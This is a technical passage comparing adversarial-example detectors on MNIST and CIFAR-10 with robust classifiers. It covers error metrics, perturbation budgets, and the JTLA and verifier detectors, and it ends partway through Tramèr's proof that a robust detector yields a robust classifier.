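# Adversarial example detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10: their robustness claims compared with robust classifiers

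## How detectors and classifiers are scored under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice, and an ordinary network that labels nearly every test photograph correctly can fail on all of them when an attacker can adjust the pixels. Researchers have tried two remedies. A robust classifier should still give the right label for a changed input. A detector is a classifier with one extra output for rejecting an input instead of labelling it. Detection seems easier because the model only has to flag the changed input, without identifying what the original image showed.

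In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) begins by asking which of two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, is harder to believe. Defence A is a classifier that stays correct on 90% of test images when the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4/255 of its full range. Defence B is a detector that achieves the same 90% against changes of up to 8/255.

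Claim A, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, would have met immediate suspicion, because the best classifier of 2021 trained without extra data reached about 79%. Claim B, for a detector, is harder to judge. The attacker can make perturbations twice as large, but the model may decline to answer, and no detector had held up long enough to serve as a baseline. Tramèr argues that the two claims are equivalent if running time is ignored, because anyone who had the detector in B could use it to build the classifier in A, though that classifier would be far too slow to use.

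That comparison needs both percentages to count the same kind of failure over the same kind of budget. Published papers differ on both.

### Pixels and budgets

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are both small image datasets. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, each in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky made with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Both datasets store these numbers as integers from 0 to 255. Robustness researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of eight steps on the original scale is written as 8/255, or about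 0.031.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance from the original image that the attacker may use. Two ways of measuring distance dominate. For a perturbation δ with entries δᵢ,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole perturbation. An l∞ budget is easier to picture because interpreting an l2 budget takes some arithmetic.

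If the attacker changes all n values by the same amount c, the l2 length of the change is c√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, limits CIFAR-10 attacks to 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2. Spread evenly, an l2 change of 0.5 shifts each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255. The attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few values. Moving k values from 0 to 1 gives an l2 length of √k. On MNIST, an l2 limit of 7 would allow the attacker to shift every pixel by 0.25 or to turn 49 pixels from blank paper to full ink, which is enough to draw an extra stroke.

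These numbers all assume pixels on the 0–1 scale. Many networks include a preprocessing step that subtracts the dataset's mean from each pixel and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the distance between two images, because it cancels in their difference, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes every distance four times as large. A perturbation of length 1 on the 0–1 scale then has length 4. The same perturbation has length 2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and length 255 on the raw 0–255 scale. An l2 budget is therefore ambiguous without its pixel scale.

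### Thresholds, rejections and errors

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and reject inputs that score above a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of untouched images that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises the FPR and reduces the FNR.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) follow the usual procedure in *Learning to Verify*. They run a second network, the verifier, beside a fixed classifier, and the score is high when the verifier gives little probability to the classifier's chosen label. They set a separate threshold for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out clean images, so about one clean image in twenty scores above it by construction. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the false positive rate (FPR) was 5.55%.

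A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught (1 − FNR) against the FPR at every threshold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for this curve in their guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, whenever a model may refuse an input, so that readers can see how refusals affect performance on clean data.

To compare a detector with a classifier one needs a single measure of failure for each. Tramèr defines three quantities. Let x be an image with true label y, drawn from the data distribution D, let d be the distance, and let ⊥ stand for rejection. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in its braces holds and 0 otherwise. The risk is the ordinary error rate on untouched images:

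$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\right].$$

The robust risk replaces the image with the worst point the attacker can reach:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\leq\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x})\neq y\}\right].$$

The maximum is 1 as soon as a single point x̂ within the budget gets a wrong label, however rare such points are. Robust accuracy is one minus this number. For a detector, the robust risk with detection is

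$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\leq\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right],$$

and one minus it is the robust accuracy with detection. An image counts as a success only if the detector labels it correctly when untouched and, at every point within the budget, either labels it correctly or rejects it.

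The first condition inside the braces, f(x) ≠ y, also covers the case where the detector rejects the clean image. Otherwise, a model that rejected every image would have perfect robustness, and a model that classified only the easiest tenth of images would come close.

The definition still favors detectors, because it doesn't penalize them for rejecting a copy of x in which one pixel's value has changed by one step, even though no attacker may have been involved. Carlini and colleagues point out that some applications need correct labels for images with a little ordinary noise, and high robust accuracy with detection doesn't show that a system provides them.

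Some papers define "robust accuracy" more loosely. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a detector paper, considers only the images that the classifier got right before the attack, and subtracts from one the share of these that end up both misclassified and accepted. Clean mistakes and clean rejections do not lower this score. One configuration in the paper scores about 93% at an FPR of 5%. If 5% of those images are rejected when clean, the figure could fall to about 88% under Tramèr's definition, and counting the classifier's clean mistakes would lower it further.

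### From two error rates to one

Many detector papers give an FPR, an FNR and the classifier's ordinary test error, but no robust risk with detection. One can still bound it. For a given image, the detector fails in Tramèr's sense if at least one of these events happens:

- the classifier mislabels the clean image;
- the detector rejects the clean image;
- some point within the budget gets a wrong label and the detector accepts it.

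The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \leq \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error}.$$

The clean error here is the classifier's error with rejection switched off. Otherwise, the risk defined above would already include the rejected clean images, and the FPR would be counted twice.

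Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, for example, rejects 5.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images and accepts 57.2% of the attacks aimed at it at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier mislabels 7.0% of clean images. These reported rates sum to 69.8%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 30.2%.

The formula gives a lower bound on accuracy because it counts some images more than once. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, the classifier mislabels 50, the detector rejects 50 when clean, and an attack succeeds on 100. The formula gives 200 failures and an accuracy of 80%. But the detector tends to reject images that the classifier mislabels. If 40 of the mislabelled images are also rejected, and 10 of the successful attacks start from images already mislabelled or rejected, there are actually 150 failures and the accuracy is 85%.

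The FNR can also make the converted figure understate a detector's claimed robustness. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compute it only over attacks that fooled the classifier, so images on which the attack failed are left out instead of counting in the defence's favour. This hardly matters in their tests, where more than 96% of attacks succeeded. Tramèr notes that a detector's actual claim can only be stronger than the converted figure, so if that figure already looks implausibly high, the original claim looks even less plausible.

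Papers that report only the area under the ROC curve (AUC) contain almost no figures that can be converted for comparison with classifiers. The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image, so random guessing gives 50%. It averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that reject half the clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an AUC of 79% against their l∞ attack on CIFAR-10, but at a false positive rate of 5% the detector catches only 39% of the attacks. Against an l2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the AUC is 65% and the detector catches 2.7% at the same false positive rate.

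An AUC alone gives only a weak bound on a detector's error rates. Because the ROC curve never falls, FPR × FNR cannot exceed 1 − AUC at any threshold. With an AUC of 99%, a threshold with an FPR of 10% has an FNR of at most 10%. With an AUC of 79% and an FPR of 5%, the inequality allows an FNR of 100%. Tramèr excluded papers that report only AUC from his comparison because he had no useful bound for them.

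A more serious problem is how the FNR is measured. The conversion is valid when the FNR refers to the worst point within the budget, but evaluations measure how often particular attacks get through. Tramèr treats such rates as an approximation of the worst case, but it can be a very poor one. An attack on a detector must both produce a wrong label and keep the suspicion score low, while attacks designed for undefended classifiers attempt only the first. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed attacks directly at the scores of four simpler detectors on CIFAR-10, none caught more than 0.6% of the adversarial examples at an FPR of 5%. Their AUCs fell to about 3% or lower, which means that the detectors usually rated adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean images.

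Double counting makes a converted figure lower than the claimed value, and weak attacks make it higher than the true value.

### What an attack or a certificate establishes

The worst case is also hard to measure for robust classifiers, because computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers instead search for altered images that the model misclassifies. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in small steps that increase the model's error, bringing it back within the perturbation budget after each step. The RobustBench leaderboard relies on AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. One of the four uses no gradients, to help avoid scoring a model as robust merely because it is hard to differentiate.

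An attack gives an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, because every adversarial example it finds is a definite failure but any it misses are counted as successes. A demonstration in the software package for *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests one robust classifier from 2019 on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The classifier labels 46 of the untouched images correctly. After a simple PGD attack at 8/255, it still labels 29 (58%) correctly. With the same model and images, two of the four AutoAttack components reduce this to 26 (52%) because they find adversarial examples that PGD missed.

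The classifiers that score best on this measure come from adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the network during training and teaches it to label them correctly. In the package's list of CIFAR-10 models, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack at 8/255, while the best entry has 73.71% under attack at the same size.

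*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher robust accuracy at the same budget, 76.63%, but the two figures should not be ranked together because this model's output involves random draws. Croce and colleagues exclude such models from the benchmark because the label for the same image can change between runs, which changes what robust accuracy means.

Attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certification gives a lower one. A certified classifier comes with a method that can prove, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have such a proof, so no future attack within the budget can push accuracy on those test images below it. Suppose an attack breaks a classifier on 45 of 100 images and certificates cover 40. The true robust accuracy on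 those 100 images is then between 40% and 55%. The lower limit is often far too low, because the method may fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact safe. As Carlini and colleagues stress, it also holds only for the images that have been checked.

Both limits apply to one model at a time. Breaking every published classifier would not rule out a better one, and a certificate for one network does not limit how robust another could be. The 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 in Tramèr's puzzle was the record in 2021, so a detector whose rates imply 90% would be very surprising given how much work had gone into classifiers by then, but it would not contradict any theorem. An upper limit for all classifiers would have to come from the images themselves, for instance from two images with different labels so close together that a single point lies within the perturbation budget of both.

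## What detector papers report, and why detection looked easier

Researchers who built detectors had good reason to expect detection to be easier than robust classification. If an attacker alters a photograph of a frog until a network labels it a ship, a robust classifier still has to label it a frog, while a detector only has to recognize that the image doesn't look like a typical ship.

Flagging attacked images can be much easier than labelling them correctly, at least when the attack ignores the detector. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) introduced a detector called JTLA, short for Joint statistical Testing across DNN Layers for Anomalies. An earlier version, ReBeL, also guessed the original label of the images it flagged. It was tested with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, a standard search for a small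 l2 perturbation that changes the label. With a threshold set to reject 2% of clean images, the combined system labelled 94.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 52.7% of the attacked ones. When the attack aimed for a more confident wrong label, accuracy fell to 26.5%. On the same dataset, JTLA ranked CW examples above clean images with an average precision of 0.97 out of 1.

### Traces inside the network

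Detector papers also rely on the claim that an attack may change a network's final label without making every earlier layer's output match the new label. A network turns an image into class scores through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called its representation. Standard attacks alter the image to change the final scores, but they don't directly constrain the earlier layers. If the altered image still looks like a frog, some of those layers may still respond as they do to frogs, even though the final label is "ship". A statistical test could then detect the attack by comparing the layers' representations with the label.

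Raghuram and colleagues point out that an adversarial example need not be unusual overall, since it is only a small step from a real photograph. A general test for odd images could easily miss it. They hypothesize that the altered image is typical of its true class c but atypical of the class c′ that the network assigns to it. The detector should therefore compare the image with members of both the predicted class and every class it might have come from.

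Detectors also looked practical. Adversarial training changes how the classifier is trained and often lowers its accuracy on clean images. A detector can work alongside an existing network, and a person or a slower system can examine the inputs it flags. It can also require little extra computation. On CIFAR-10, JTLA took less than three minutes for each of the five test splits that Raghuram and colleagues ran.

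None of this depends on which statistic a detector uses. Much of the early literature proposes different statistics that should distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones.

### Density, dimension, distance and noise

Feinman and colleagues proposed measuring density in 2017. They take the representation φ(x) from the network's last hidden layer and measure how crowded its surroundings are with training images of the predicted class t:

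$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here X_t is the set of training images with that label, and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. A low density suggests the image does not belong to the class the network assigned it. The detector also measures uncertainty by running the network several times, randomly switching off some units each time, and recording how much the output varies. Feinman and colleagues' code for *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) feeds both numbers to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each. The training data include images with random noise of about the same l2 size as the attacks, labelled harmless, so that the detector cannot succeed merely by detecting that pixels have changed.

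Ma and colleagues (2018) used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one moves away from a point. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, which corresponds to a dimension of two. With r_i as the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

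The detector is based on the idea that an attack moves a representation off the region where natural images lie and into surroundings that spread out in more directions, which raises the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It computes LID at many layers and feeds the values to a logistic classifier. It does not use the predicted class.

The detector of Lee and colleagues (2018) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class at each layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

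$$M_\ell(x) = \min_c\,(x^{(\ell)}-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x^{(\ell)}-\mu_c).$$

In this formula, x^(ℓ) is the representation at layer ℓ, μ_c is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how representations normally vary around the averages. Deviations count less in directions where natural images differ a lot. A logistic classifier again weights the layers. Raghuram and colleagues object that a single Gaussian may describe intermediate layers poorly, because their values are often all nonnegative and may form several clusters within one class.

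Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) used noise instead of neighbours. Let f_y and f_z be the network's scores for its predicted class y and some other class z. Their detector adds random noise η to the image and records the average change in the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\big(f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big)-\big(f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big)\right].$$

A carefully tuned adversarial perturbation may be fragile. If it is, adding noise to the image tends to shift the classifier's scores back towards the true class, while an unmodified image of a ship is still classified as a ship. The detector standardises the change in scores for each pair of classes and rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

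The detectors of Feinman, Ma and Lee are fitted to known attacks, so they may learn patterns specific to one attack. Roth's detector needs no adversarial examples for fitting. Raghuram and colleagues tested this risk on CIFAR-10 by fitting the Mahalanobis and LID detectors to CW examples and testing them on l∞ PGD examples. The Mahalanobis detector and JTLA performed about equally well and had the best results. When the researchers fitted the detectors to PGD and tested them on CW, the Mahalanobis detector did poorly and Roth's detector came first. They suggest that Roth's method suits CW because that attack skews the scores of one pair of classes, which is close to what the method measures. LID did badly in nearly all of their tests.

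So there are traces, but which trace appears depends on how somebody made the adversarial example. The original papers nonetheless reported high rates. Tramèr converted them to robust accuracy with detection:

| Detector | Statistic | Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.7 | at least 43% |
| Ma and colleagues | LID | MNIST | l2, 4.2 | at least 99% |
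| Lee and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 20/255 | at least 81% |
| Roth and colleagues | log-odds under noise | CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | at least 66% |

These claims cover every perturbation within a budget, but they are inferred from particular attacks. A later test gives some idea of how much robustness to those attacks can differ from robustness across the whole budget. Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked a set of detectors, including a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between features. At an l∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it accepted every adversarial example. Lee's full detector might have done somewhat better, but I don't expect the missing correlations to explain much of the gap between that result and 81% at 20/255.

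 The full detector also uses more layers, so the result does not transfer to it exactly.

### How JTLA scores an image

JTLA was an attempt to use the layers more systematically and without examples of attacks. On CIFAR-10 it runs alongside a trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, and needs labelled clean images that the network has not trained on. Raghuram and colleagues took these from the test set and used five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting the detector on four fifths of the images and testing it on the rest.

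The detector reads the representation at eight points in the ResNet, from the raw pixels to the final class scores. Some of these representations contain 65,536 numbers, so it first compresses them to at most 590. At each point it then finds the k clean images with the most similar representations and counts how many belong to each class. It sets k to n^0.4, rounded up, where n is the number of clean images available for fitting, so k is 37 for 8,000 images.

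If the network labels an image a frog, the neighbour counts should resemble those of other images it labels frogs. JTLA measures the mismatch with a likelihood-ratio statistic for multinomial counts, meaning counts of items that each fall into one of several categories. Up to a constant factor, that statistic is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i},$$

where k_i is the number of neighbours from class i, m is the number of classes, and π_i is the share of such neighbours expected for the class under test. Categories with no neighbours contribute zero.

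For example, suppose images labelled "frog" normally have 90% frogs and 10% deer among their neighbours at some layer. An image whose neighbours are 33 frogs and 4 deer gets a statistic of about 0.01, while one whose neighbours are 10 frogs and 27 deer gets about 42.

JTLA computes this statistic once for the predicted class, using clean images that the network gave the same label. It then repeats the calculation for each of the ten classes as a candidate for the true class, using clean images that belong to that class. This gives eleven statistics at each layer.

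Their typical sizes differ between layers, so the detector converts them to p-values. For the predicted class ĉ, the p-value of an observed statistic t is

$$q(t) = \Pr\left[T\geq t \mid \hat{C}=\hat{c}\right],$$

which it estimates as the share of clean images with that predicted label whose statistic is at least as large. A p-value of 0.01 means that only one clean image in a hundred looks as unusual at that layer. The candidate true classes get p-values in the same way.

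One version of JTLA combines the layers by Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values:

$$\log q_{\text{Fisher}} = \sum_{\ell}\log q\left(t^{(\ell)}\right) + \sum_{\ell_1<\ell_2}\log q\left(t^{(\ell_1)},t^{(\ell_2)}\right).$$

The second sum covers pairs of layers, in case two values are unremarkable separately but rare together. Eight layers form 28 pairs, so the combined value for each class has 36 terms. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but successive layers of one network are not independent, so the result is not a true probability. It can still rank images, and JTLA controls the false-positive rate by setting its threshold from the scores of clean images.

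The other version, aK-LPE, treats an image's statistics from all the layers as a single point. It averages the distances from that point to its nearest neighbours, from roughly the k/2-th to the 3k/2-th, to estimate how sparse the point's surroundings are. The p-value is the estimated share of clean images whose surroundings are at least as sparse. aK-LPE avoids the independence assumption but needs many clean images per class.

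Either way, the final score compares the best alternative class with the predicted one:

$$S = \frac{\max_{c\neq\hat{c}}\,q(\mathbf{t}_{c})}{q(\mathbf{t}_{\hat{c}})}.$$

Here **t** stands for the statistics from all layers, measured against the class in the subscript. For a correctly labelled clean image, the denominator should be large and the numerator small. An adversarial image of a frog labelled "ship" should have the reverse pattern, because it is plausible as a frog but not as a ship. A clean image that the network has mislabelled may be plausible as either class, which gives a score in between.

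The comparison with other classes helps. On CIFAR-10 examples from PGD with a budget of 1/255, average precision was 0.771 with the full score and 0.749 with the denominator alone. The evidence for combining many layers is more mixed. Against the same attack, using only the final class scores reduced average precision to 0.740, but against CW it stayed at 0.966. Raghuram and colleagues explain that CW works on the final scores, so its effects already show up there. Including pairs of layers brought no significant improvement, and Fisher's method usually beat the more sophisticated aK-LPE, probably because aK-LPE had too few images per class to estimate its p-values well.

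### An attack on the neighbour counts

Unlike most detector papers of its time, the JTLA paper included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker knows that the defence uses nearest neighbours in the network's layers but may not know details such as the detection threshold or the exact layers. The attacker tries to alter the image so that its neighbours come from the wrong class.

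Let c be the true class and c′ the target class, which Raghuram and colleagues set to the network's second most probable label. Let k_c and k_c′ be the number of neighbours from each class, summed over all layers. The attacker tries to minimise log(k_c/k_c′) while keeping the perturbation small.

These counts are whole numbers, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves them unchanged, and a gradient method has nothing to follow. The attack replaces each count with a sum of smooth weights. For two representations at distance d, the weight is

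$$h_\sigma = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

It is close to 1 for a near neighbour and falls towards 0 with distance. The attack tunes σ separately for each layer, so that the k nearest images receive most of the weight without the single nearest one dominating. The full objective for a perturbation δ is

$$J(\delta)=\|\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\log\sum_{\ell}\sum_{n:\,c_n=c}h_{\sigma_\ell}\big(f_\ell(x+\delta),f_\ell(x_n)\big)-\lambda\log\sum_{\ell}\sum_{n:\,c_n=c'}h_{\sigma_\ell}\big(f_\ell(x+\delta),f_\ell(x_n)\big),$$

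where f_ℓ gives the representation at layer ℓ, and x_n is a clean reference image with label c_n. The first term penalises long perturbations. The other two push the image away from its own class and towards the target.

The constant λ weights a change in neighbours against the length of the perturbation. For each image, the attack tries ten values of λ, using binary search to look for the smallest one that succeeds. Each attempt takes up to 1,000 gradient steps, and a change of variables keeps every pixel within its valid range.

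Here, an attempt "succeeds" if it changes the defence's initially correct class prediction. The objective includes neither the p-values nor the final score S, so the search targets the detector's components rather than its decision to reject.

The attack still had some effect on MNIST, where the Fisher version of JTLA performed significantly worse as perturbations grew. The aK-LPE version did better than every other detector tested. Raghuram and colleagues attribute the difference to having aimed the attack at the Fisher version. The good aK-LPE result therefore comes from an attack designed for another version, and an attacker who knew aK-LPE was running would have targeted that version instead.

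### From a plot to two error rates

Raghuram and colleagues plot average precision and a partial area under the ROC curve against the l2 norm of the perturbations. They do not give false-positive and false-negative rates for a stated perturbation budget. The meaning of each point on such a plot depends on how they selected the adversarial examples behind it.

They sort the adversarial examples by perturbation norm, then choose twelve evenly spaced values for the share of adversarial examples in the test data, from 0.5% up to at most 30%. For each share, they take the examples with the shortest perturbations, add all the clean images, and compute the detector's performance. Each point's horizontal position is the length of the longest perturbation included.

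A point at 8.9 therefore covers every selected example with a norm up to 8.9. If an attack stopped at a norm of 3, the example is counted at 3, although an attacker with a budget of 8.9 could have continued and tried to lower the detector's score. The cap also excludes the longest perturbations. If a test split had 2,000 clean images and 2,000 adversarial ones, the cap would be 1,200 (30% of the total), and the plot would omit the 800 adversarial images with the longest perturbations.

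Average precision also depends on the share of inputs that are adversarial. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are adversarial, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images. Its precision is about 8% when 0.5% of the inputs are adversarial, and 89% when 30% are. If average precision rises with the perturbation norm, part of the rise may come from the larger share of attacks, even if larger perturbations are no easier to detect.

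The partial area under the ROC curve does not have this problem. Raghuram and colleagues compute it only for false-positive rates below 20%, since few people would use a detector that rejects more clean images than that. The partial area also bounds the error rates. The ROC curve never falls, so if the detection rate averages 95% over that range, it must be at least 95% at a false-positive rate of 20%.

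Tramèr reports figures for JTLA in this form, although he does not show how he obtained them. For adaptive l2 attacks, he gives an FNR of at most 5% on MNIST (ε = 8.9) and at most 19% on CIFAR-10 (ε = 4), both at an FPR of at most 20%. Combined with the classifier's clean error, these rates give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10. Most of the shortfall from 100% on MNIST comes from allowing the detector to reject up to 20% of clean digits.

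### What 8.9 measures

Those budgets look enormous on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, but Raghuram and colleagues never state which scale they used. In describing the attack, they say only that inputs lie between two limits, a and b.

Preprocessing may have inflated the norms. A tutorial hosted by CoCalc defines an MNIST network with the same layer sizes as JTLA's. Its code subtracts the dataset's mean, 0.1307, from every pixel of the test images and divides by the standard deviation, 0.3081. If the JTLA norms refer to pixels prepared in this way, 8.9 corresponds to about 2.7 on the 0–1 scale.

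The same two numbers imply that a typical MNIST image, treated as a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, has a length of about 9.4. On that scale, a perturbation of length 8.9 could fade the whole digit to about 5% of its original intensity. An attack that tries to keep its perturbations short should rarely need one that long, which makes the rescaled reading quite plausible. It is not certain, because a poorly performing attack could also produce very long perturbations.

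CIFAR-10 has the same ambiguity. If the preprocessing divided each colour value by about 0.25, the budget of 4 would shrink to about 1. Tramèr uses both norms as published. Any conclusion that depends on the absolute size of JTLA's perturbations must also allow for the smaller values.

### Detectors since 2025

Later detectors also look for traces of attacks in a network's layers. *A Few Large Shifts* assumes that an attack causes large changes in a few layers and leaves the others comparatively stable. Its detector uses two inconsistency tests, Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing, and needs only clean images for calibration. The evaluation covers both standard and adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. GraphRectify, a 2026 method also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, represents intermediate features as graphs to transfer a detector from one network architecture to another.

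Vashagh and Razavi-Far's signature-guided verifier tests more directly whether such traces help. For each class, they identify up to 256 activations, or individual values inside the network, that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. These form the class's activation signature. They use the signatures only to make harder adversarial examples for training, and the detector does not check new images against them.

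The verifier begins as a copy of the classifier. During its training, an attack looks for an altered image u within an l∞ distance of 8/255 from the original x, approximately minimising

$$\ell\big(f(u),r\big)-\lambda_v\,\ell\big(g(u),y\big)+\lambda_s\,G(u,r).$$

Here f is the fixed classifier, g the verifier, y the true label, r the attacker's target label, and ℓ the usual classification loss. The first term makes the classifier predict r. The second makes the verifier stop predicting y, and G penalises activations that do not resemble the signature of r. The verifier then learns to assign y to these images.

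This is close to adversarial training with a second network. The verifier gives "ship" little probability largely because it has learned to recognise the altered frog, which is the task that detection was supposed to avoid. Nearly all of the detector's robustness comes from that training. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 53.8% of attacks with the training and 99.8% without it.

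The signatures, by contrast, made detection slightly worse. Across three training runs, the full method accepted 57.2% of PGD attacks, compared with 51.1% when Vashagh and Razavi-Far left the signature term out. Signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Layer traces did not help here against an attacker who took the detector into account, though they may still help in other detectors.

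Every attack in the evaluation optimised against both the verifier's score and the classifier's label. The attacks were PGD; APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically; a method that refines candidates from AutoAttack; and a CW-style l2 attack. The verifier was trained only against PGD. For each attack, the test used 1,000 successful adversarial examples, 100 for each of the ten target classes. The table compares the resulting rates with those Tramèr gives for JTLA.

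| Detector and dataset | Attack | Budget | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTLA, MNIST | neighbour counts | l2, 8.9 (scale unstated) | at most 20% | at most 5% |
| JTLA, CIFAR-10 | neighbour counts | l2, 4 (scale unstated) | at most 20% | at most 19% |
| Signature-guided verifier, CIFAR-10 | PGD | l∞, 8/255 | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| Signature-guided verifier, CIFAR-10 | APGD | l∞, 8/255 | 5.6% | 57.5% |
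| Signature-guided verifier, CIFAR-10 | refined AutoAttack | l∞, 8/255 | 5.6% | 57.1% |
| Signature-guided verifier, CIFAR-10 | CW-style | l2, 3.0 | 5.6% | 95.6% |

The three l∞ attacks give almost identical rates, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on one optimiser, although the attacks are closely related and use the same budget. The l2 budget of 3.0 allows every perturbation from the l∞ tests and many others, because changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of only 1.74. With this larger budget, the attack got past the verifier nearly every time.

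## The argument that a robust detector yields a robust classifier

Every false-negative rate quoted so far depends on the attacks researchers tried, and a stronger attack could raise it. Tramèr showed how to question such a rate without building a new attack. If a detector is as robust as its rates suggest at some distance, it can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels images attacked at half that distance. Researchers have measured the robustness of classifiers for years, so we can compare the detector's implied robustness with their results.

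### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let d be a metric, such as the l2 or l∞ distance. Suppose a detector f_det has clean risk α, meaning that it mislabels or rejects a share α of untouched images, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem states that one can then build a classifier f_clf, which never rejects, with

$$R(f_{\text{clf}})\leq\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\varepsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}})\leq\beta.$$

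The classifier receives an input x̂, which may be an attacked version of some image x, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label that the detector gives to that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

The original image x is among the inputs searched, because the attacker moved it by at most ε/2. If the detector is robust at x, every accepted input that the search can reach has the same label as x, so the classifier can return the label of any of them even though it can't identify x.

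The clean risk is easy to bound. On a clean image, the classifier returns the detector's label whenever the detector accepts, so it can only be wrong where the detector was wrong or rejected the image, and both cases already count towards α.

For attacked images, suppose the classifier gives a wrong label ŷ to some x̂ within ε/2 of an image x with true label y. This could have happened in three ways.

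- The detector accepted x̂ and labelled it ŷ. Then x̂ is a mislabelled, accepted input within ε of x, so the detector is not robust at x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the classifier copied ŷ from an accepted input x′ within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x')\leq d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

If the classifier's wrong label came from an accepted input x′, then x′ is a mislabelled, accepted input within the detector's budget, so the detector is not robust at x. Otherwise, the detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂, and the classifier guessed. Since x lies in that region, the detector rejects the unperturbed image, which counts as a failure under the definition of robust risk with detection.

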